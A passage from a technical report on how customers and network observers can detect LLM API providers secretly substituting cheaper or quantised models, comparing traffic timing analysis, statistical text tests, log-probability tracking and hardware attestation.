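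The 66.5% accuracy with timing features alone is a better estimate of the accuracy if every message had the same size. It could be too low, because padding would leave some evidence that the timing features omit, such as the number of packets in each burst. It could also be too high for an ordinary connection, which has more network noise. Random padding would leave more information than padding every message to the same size.

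Researchers could easily test this directly. A customer could send the same prompts to several OpenAI models with the obfuscation field turned on and off, then compare how well a classifier identifies the models from each set of recordings. Researchers could also simulate padding and batching on the traces from Pouryousef and colleagues, as McDonald and Bar Or did for prompts.

### One answer at two speeds

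Until someone runs such a test, a simple example can show what each defence would hide. Suppose a provider advertises a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token but secretly uses one that takes 12. Ignoring network noise and the time needed to read the prompt, the advertised model would take 6.0 seconds to produce a 300-token answer, and the substitute would take 3.6.

| How the server sends the answer | Advertised model | Substitute | What the observer still learns | What the customer still learns |
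|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, random padding | A message every 20 ms | A message every 12 ms | Speed, number of tokens, rough average token length | The text and every gap |
| One token at a time, equal sizes | A message every 20 ms | A message every 12 ms | Speed and number of tokens | The text and every gap |
| Batches of five tokens | A batch every 100 ms | A batch every 60 ms | Average speed, number of batches, length of the text in each | The text and average speed |
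| Five tokens released every 100 ms | A batch every 100 ms | A batch every 100 ms | Number of batches and length of the text in each | The text, but not the speed |
| No streaming | One response after 6.0 s | One response after 3.6 s | Total wait and total size | The text and total wait |

#### Padding

Neither kind of padding affects when messages leave the server, so the difference between 20 and 12 milliseconds remains. Random padding also leaves some information about size, because the random amounts average out over a long answer. If each message gets between 0 and 15 extra bytes, the padding has a standard deviation of about 4.6 bytes, but its average over 300 messages has a standard deviation of only 4.6/√300 ≈ 0.27 bytes.

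An observer who knows the size of the wrapper and the usual amount of padding could estimate the average token length quite well. They could also detect repeated differences in the wrapper, such as a longer model name. Padding every packet to the same size would hide both the name and the token lengths.

#### Batching

Sending tokens in batches of five hides the gaps between individual tokens but not the average speed. The substitute's batches still arrive every 60 milliseconds instead of the advertised model's 100. The customer can count the tokens in each batch and calculate the average time per token. The observer may have to estimate the token count from the batch's size, but can compare the timing of the batches with earlier recordings of the advertised model without knowing the count.

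Batching can even make a single gap more informative. If network jitter gives each arrival time a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the jitter in the gap between two arrivals has a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds. That is larger than the 8-millisecond difference between the models' gaps for single tokens, but much smaller than the 40-millisecond difference for batches of five. Batching leaves fewer gaps to measure, but the total time from the first batch to the last is still 5.9 seconds for one model and 3.54 seconds for the other.

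#### A fixed release

The fixed release removes the difference in timing, so even the customer can't recover the substitute's original speed. The substitute produces five tokens in 60 milliseconds, but the server holds them until the next 100-millisecond mark. By the end of the answer, tokens are waiting 2.4 seconds.

Real models don't take exactly 20 milliseconds for each token, so the advertised model would often just miss a release. The server could avoid this by starting the releases 100 milliseconds later. If the time for each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, the total for 300 tokens has a standard deviation of about 35 milliseconds. The extra 100 milliseconds would then be enough for all but about one answer in 250.

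Heavy load could still reveal the substitute. If it made both models 50% slower, the advertised model would take 150 milliseconds to generate five tokens and would miss its scheduled releases, while the substitute would take only 90 and would still be on time. To hide the difference at busy hours, the provider would need a schedule slow enough for its slowest model under its heaviest load, which would make every customer wait longer.

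The batches still differ in size, so the observer learns something about the wording. To hide this as well, the provider would have to make the batches equal in size and add some dummy batches at the end to disguise the length of the answer.

Delaying only the first token wouldn't hide the model's speed. *Mirage* (2026) points out that a model may keep generating while the server holds the first token back. After 600 milliseconds, the advertised model would have 30 tokens ready and the substitute would have 50, and they would arrive in a burst. *Mirage* proposes delaying the whole stream by the same amount to hide whether the server had stored work from an earlier prompt. That avoids the burst but leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged, so it wouldn't hide which model was answering.

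#### No streaming

Without streaming, the observer sees only the total wait and the total size. A wait of 3.6 seconds could mean 300 tokens at 12 milliseconds each or 180 tokens at 20. If tokens average 4.5 characters, the longer answer contains about 1,350 bytes of text and the shorter one about 810, so the size helps distinguish the two cases. Padding all answers to the same total size would remove that clue.

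The customer can count the tokens and choose prompts that produce answers of different lengths. Suppose the advertised model takes half a second to read the prompt, and that in total an answer of 100 tokens takes 2.5 seconds and one of 300 tokens takes 6.5. Subtracting the first total from the second removes the time spent reading the prompt and leaves 4 seconds for the extra 200 tokens, or 20 milliseconds each. Changes in server load would make each measurement less certain, but the customer could repeat it many times.

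### Hiding a model and imitating another

A defence can hide which model is answering by making every model's traffic look alike. A dishonest provider would instead want a substitute's traffic to look like the advertised model's. Padding and batching are usually meant for concealment, but the same delay can serve either purpose. If a provider releases five tokens every 100 milliseconds for all its models and tells its customers, they know the timing doesn't show which model they are getting. But if the provider uses this schedule only to slow down a substitute, customers may take the familiar speed as a sign that nothing has changed.

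The expected timing therefore doesn't prove that a provider is honest. How much it should reassure a customer depends on how many dishonest providers disguise their timing. Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute the model, and a timing test passes 95% of honest endpoints and 10% of the dishonest ones that don't disguise their timing. Dishonest endpoints that do disguise it pass as often as honest ones.

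| Share of dishonest endpoints that disguise their timing | Chance of substitution after a pass | Chance of substitution after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 49% |
| Half | 2.8% | 33% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If all dishonest providers disguise their timing, the test is useless. If only half do, a pass still lowers the chance of substitution, but much less than if none did. A failure also becomes weaker evidence, because honest endpoints account for a larger share of the failures.

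A dishonest provider that imitated another model's packet sizes would deceive only the network observer. It would also have to change the answers to deceive the customer.

McDonald and Bar Or think that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably batched tokens to send fewer messages or update the user's screen less often, not to hide anything. A customer should therefore not treat heavy batching as a sign of cheating.

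## Checks that use the text, token probabilities or hardware attestation

A customer can read the answers as well as time them. A model generates each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An audit that uses the text therefore has to compare many answers.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a two-sample test. The customer collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider, using the same prompts and settings. The test then checks whether the two sets of answers are consistent with a single distribution.

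To measure the distance between the two sets, Gao and colleagues take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token:

distance = (average matches between two trusted answers) + (average matches between two of the provider's answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

Suppose these averages are 12, 14 and 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the provider runs the advertised model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance about zero. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the customer can reject the provider's claim.

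With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (marked with a hidden pattern in the choice of words). It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, even though a provider would save money by making that kind of swap.

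In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies, and 11 failed. Most of the audits cost well under a dollar. A failure shows only that an endpoint's answers differ from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, for example, differed about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also less varied than they should have been. A lower temperature could have that effect without any change of model.

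*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt from the provider, so the customer can send questions that look like ordinary use. The customer runs the advertised model locally, generates 100 answers to the same prompt, and ranks the provider's answer among them by how unlikely its tokens are. If the provider runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A substitute's answers tend to bunch together, often at the unlikely end. The test works only for models with published weights.

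Zhu and colleagues found that the equality test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This trivial difference shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in 19%.

### Quantised copies and partial substitution

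Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their eight-bit copies. They trained four kinds of text classifier on 10,000 answers from each version, and every accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as chance. In an earlier study, the same approach had been about 98% accurate for unrelated models and 80% for different sizes within a family. Asking the models about themselves didn't help either. They usually named their family and developer correctly, but they answered questions about size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time.

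Those classifiers used one answer at a time, while the equality test combines evidence from hundreds. Even so, Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models, the test detected an eight-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the copy. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

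These results are less encouraging than those of Gao and colleagues, who found the test strong against every kind of altered copy except 16-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues also had trouble detecting eight-bit copies. The rank test's power, averaged over substitution rates from zero to 100%, was 39–64% against four-bit copies of three models but only 5–13% against eight-bit copies.

An undetectable copy may also do little harm. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, the eight-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. But quantisation lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%, so a customer can't assume that it is harmless for every task.

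### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, often along with those for several alternatives. These log probabilities reveal much more about the model than the text does. For instance, quantisation might change a token's probability from 0.93 to 0.91, but the model would still nearly always choose that token.

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. A check that uses them still has to allow for some variation, because the same model gave slightly different values on different GPUs and with different serving software. A provider can also stop returning log probabilities.

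*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that such a test needs little data. The researchers sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and averaged each candidate token's log probability over ten requests. They tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the equality test. AUC is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The log probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

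One such request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for sampling the equality test's prompts hourly. But only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large aggregator, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

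The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and providers may not say which one changed. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

### Three text tests from 2026

#### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by the answers they tend to give to trivial questions. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, for a total of 40 prompts, and repeated most of them 30 times. Collecting all the responses cost $34.44.

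To test a claimed identity, Bruckner compared how often each answer occurred in two sets of replies. With all 40 prompts, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, measured at the threshold where it rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones. At that threshold, an auditor checking 100 honest endpoints would wrongly flag about seven. With eight prompts, or about 120 requests, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

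The rate could be higher in practice, because the genuine comparisons used two halves of the same collection, each with the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, because their one-word replies come after hidden reasoning. The excluded models include some of the expensive ones that a provider would have most reason to replace.

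#### Random strings

IRIS, an audit by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, sends prompts for random digits or strings, such as a sequence of 16 coin flips. It computes 179 features of each reply, including how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are. A classifier then labels the reply as usual or unusual for the advertised model. If the substitute model is known, IRIS also estimates the share of requests that went to it. The estimate depends on where the rate of unusual replies falls between the genuine model's rate and the substitute's.

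In simulated mixtures of real replies, IRIS's estimate of the share of requests sent to a substitute model was typically off by about 4 percentage points. Single audits were less precise. In three live tests where the researchers sent 30% of requests to a known substitute, the estimates were 26%, 30% and 43%. With 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, but a 10% substitution only 30% of the time. Those figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, because their replies were too similar for the test.

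A dishonest provider could undermine both IRIS and Bruckner's test by detecting the audit questions. Tian's filter recognised common ones, including requests for random numbers, almost every time, although Bruckner argues that everyday questions are hard to filter because an auditor can reword them endlessly.

#### Answers the advertised model would rarely write

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, can use ordinary prompts. It runs the advertised model locally to score how surprising each returned answer is. A token's surprisal, s, is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. The score for a whole answer is

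z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where H is the surprisal that the model would expect at that point and σ² is its variance. Genuine answers should score around zero, and few should exceed 3.

An honest host may use a different temperature from the auditor, which makes all its answers either more surprising or less surprising. The audit therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight in the main tests. A substitute that handles 10% of 200 requests produces about 20 of the answers, and some of them will stand out at any temperature.

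The researchers set these thresholds using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations each of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The thresholds kept the false alarm rate at 6.9% or less on the 26 honest endpoints. The researchers then simulated 10% substitution with 16 combinations of substitute model, host and answer length. With 200 requests, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the 16 combinations.

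All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. For long answers, the audit detected this substitute 69% of the time when the answers came from one host, but almost never when they came from the developer's own platform. So the host can affect the result of a text-based test too.

The researchers also set thresholds for the rank test and the equality test so that they accepted the same legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither test detected any 10% substitution by the main substitutes. The researchers had adapted both tests, but a version of the equality test closer to the original also failed, even at 25% substitution.

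### Which differences count as substitution

IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same open model, whereas *API-TAIL* accepted all 26 of its ordinary hosts. These results don't conflict, because the two audits test different claims. IRIS checks whether the provider's answers have the same distribution as one reference host's. *API-TAIL* checks whether they fit any of several acceptable deployments:

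Q = P_c for some configuration c in C

C is the list of configurations that the auditor accepts as honest. A longer list reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat.

Researchers have drawn up this list differently. Gao and colleagues accepted only 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so an eight-bit copy would count as a deviation even if the provider had disclosed it. *API-TAIL* accepts some eight-bit and four-bit copies, so an audit with its list is meant to ignore most quantisation. It also accepts settings that discourage repetition and a default system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a host adds to each request.

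Some hosts are hard to classify. *API-TAIL* treated hosts that used the four-bit format FP4 as special cases. They all passed on short answers, but on long answers the audit flagged the five FP4 hosts of Gemma between 2% and 53% of the time. Some of those five also ignored the requested temperature, so quantisation may not be the cause. Another host appears to have been running the advertised model, but the audit flagged it 79–99% of the time because the host added its own system prompt.

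Zhang, Zhang and Qin exclude changes in temperature or reasoning effort from their definition, arguing that a gateway billing by the token gains nothing from such changes. A reseller charging a flat fee could still save money by cutting reasoning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspected such a cut when Gemini 2.5 Flash did so badly on medical questions. The customer would get worse answers, but the change would fall outside the scope of IRIS.

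Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model. In ten of them, the two hosts' outputs were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Microsoft's Azure and through OpenAI. Bruckner lists updated weights, approved quantisation and caching as possible innocent causes.

Whether a provider is cheating depends on what it promised, so an auditor should list the acceptable configurations from the provider's description of its service before collecting any answers.

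The auditor should also report a difference in the answers separately from a substitution of the model. If the answers have changed but are still closest to the advertised model's, a change of settings or precision is more likely. If they now resemble a cheaper model's, the case for substitution is much stronger, though the auditor can still confuse the advertised model's close relatives with one another.

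### Hardware attestation

Hardware can provide more direct evidence of which model is running by issuing an attestation, a signed statement of what software it loaded. Attestation is a feature of trusted execution environments, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the owner's operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one for language models that protects the processor, the GPUs and the links between them.

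A customer could use this to check a model as follows:

1. The provider starts its server inside a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer.
2. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. The server software computes a hash of the model's weights and adds it to the signed evidence.
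4. The customer checks the signatures and compares the hashes with published ones.

The third step is essential because the hardware alone doesn't identify the model. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's report shows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in protected mode, and the processor's report covers the software loaded at startup. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that customers trust the hash of the weights because they trust the software that computed it. That software has to be open for inspection, but the weights can stay secret. The paper also proposes running benchmarks inside protected hardware, so that customers could use the hash of a secret model to learn how well the model scores.

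A hardware attestation that includes a hash of the weights file would show whether the model had been quantised, since an eight-bit file has a different hash from a 16-bit one. It would reveal a system prompt or a sampling setting only if the signed evidence covered it.

Partial substitution is harder to rule out, because the attestation describes a machine, not the path of each request. A provider could attest one server that runs the advertised model and send half of its requests to another. To prevent this, the customer's encrypted connection must end inside the attested machine and use a key that the attestation covers. An ordinary reseller decrypts requests on its own router, so it would have to stop doing so or attest the router too.

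The protection seems to reduce performance only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama on one H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

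The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate. It needs suitable GPUs, server software that others can inspect, and a service that issues attestations. Someone, such as the model's developer, also has to publish the correct hash, and the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer. A dishonest provider can refuse to offer attestation, but it can't easily stop customers from analysing the answers they have paid for.

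Other methods also need the provider's help. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that generating one takes several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical tests from checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An auditor who has the seed and the weights can rerun a request and compare the tokens directly, allowing for small numerical differences.

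### Where traffic analysis still helps

The table compares these methods for a customer, except that the padding column also covers a network observer.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra requests per check | Sensitivity to quantised copies | Effect of padding | Reliance on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic analysis | Packet times and sizes, earlier traces | None | Not tested; speed may change | Hides sizes from a network observer, but not timing | None, but the provider can disguise its timing |
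| Text classifier | Text, thousands of labelled answers | A few | None found at eight bits | None | None |
| Equality test | Text, trusted reference | About 250 | Conflicting results at eight bits | None | None |
| Rank test | Text, model weights | About 100, or none | Moderate at four bits, weak at eight | None | None |
| One-word answers | Text, trusted reference | 120–600 | Not tested directly | None | None |
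| Random strings (IRIS) | Text, trusted reference | About 80 | Detected a four-bit copy | None | None |
| Count of surprising answers | Text, model weights | About 200, or none | Low by design | None | None |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities, trusted reference or earlier results | About 10, one token each | High | None | Must return probabilities |
| Hardware attestation | Signed report, published hashes | None | Exact | None | Complete |

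Two of the text-based tests may need no extra requests because they can score the answers that a customer's users already receive. But both need the model's weights, so they don't work for proprietary models such as GPT or Claude. Most endpoints also don't return log probabilities. For a proprietary model without them, timing may be the only check that covers every request with almost no overhead.

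The savings are small for someone who watches a single endpoint. One *API-TAIL* audit costs at most $0.16 in API charges, so daily audits would cost less than $60 a year, plus 12 to 49 hours of GPU time. The savings matter more to a company that uses hundreds of endpoints. Timing also covers requests that a scheduled test would miss, such as the later turns of the long conversations in which the resellers Tian studied switched models.

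A customer could record the time to first token and the inter-token times of every answer, and compare each day's times with earlier times for similar prompts. If a change lasted more than a day, the customer could run a text-based test on both the provider and a reference endpoint. The customer should base any accusation on the result of that test rather than on the timing. The customer should also run the test occasionally when the timing hasn't changed, because timing wouldn't reveal a substitute that runs at the advertised model's speed.

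A network observer could raise the same kind of alarm but would then have to ask the customer to run the stronger test. If the traffic were padded, the observer would have little more than timing to use.
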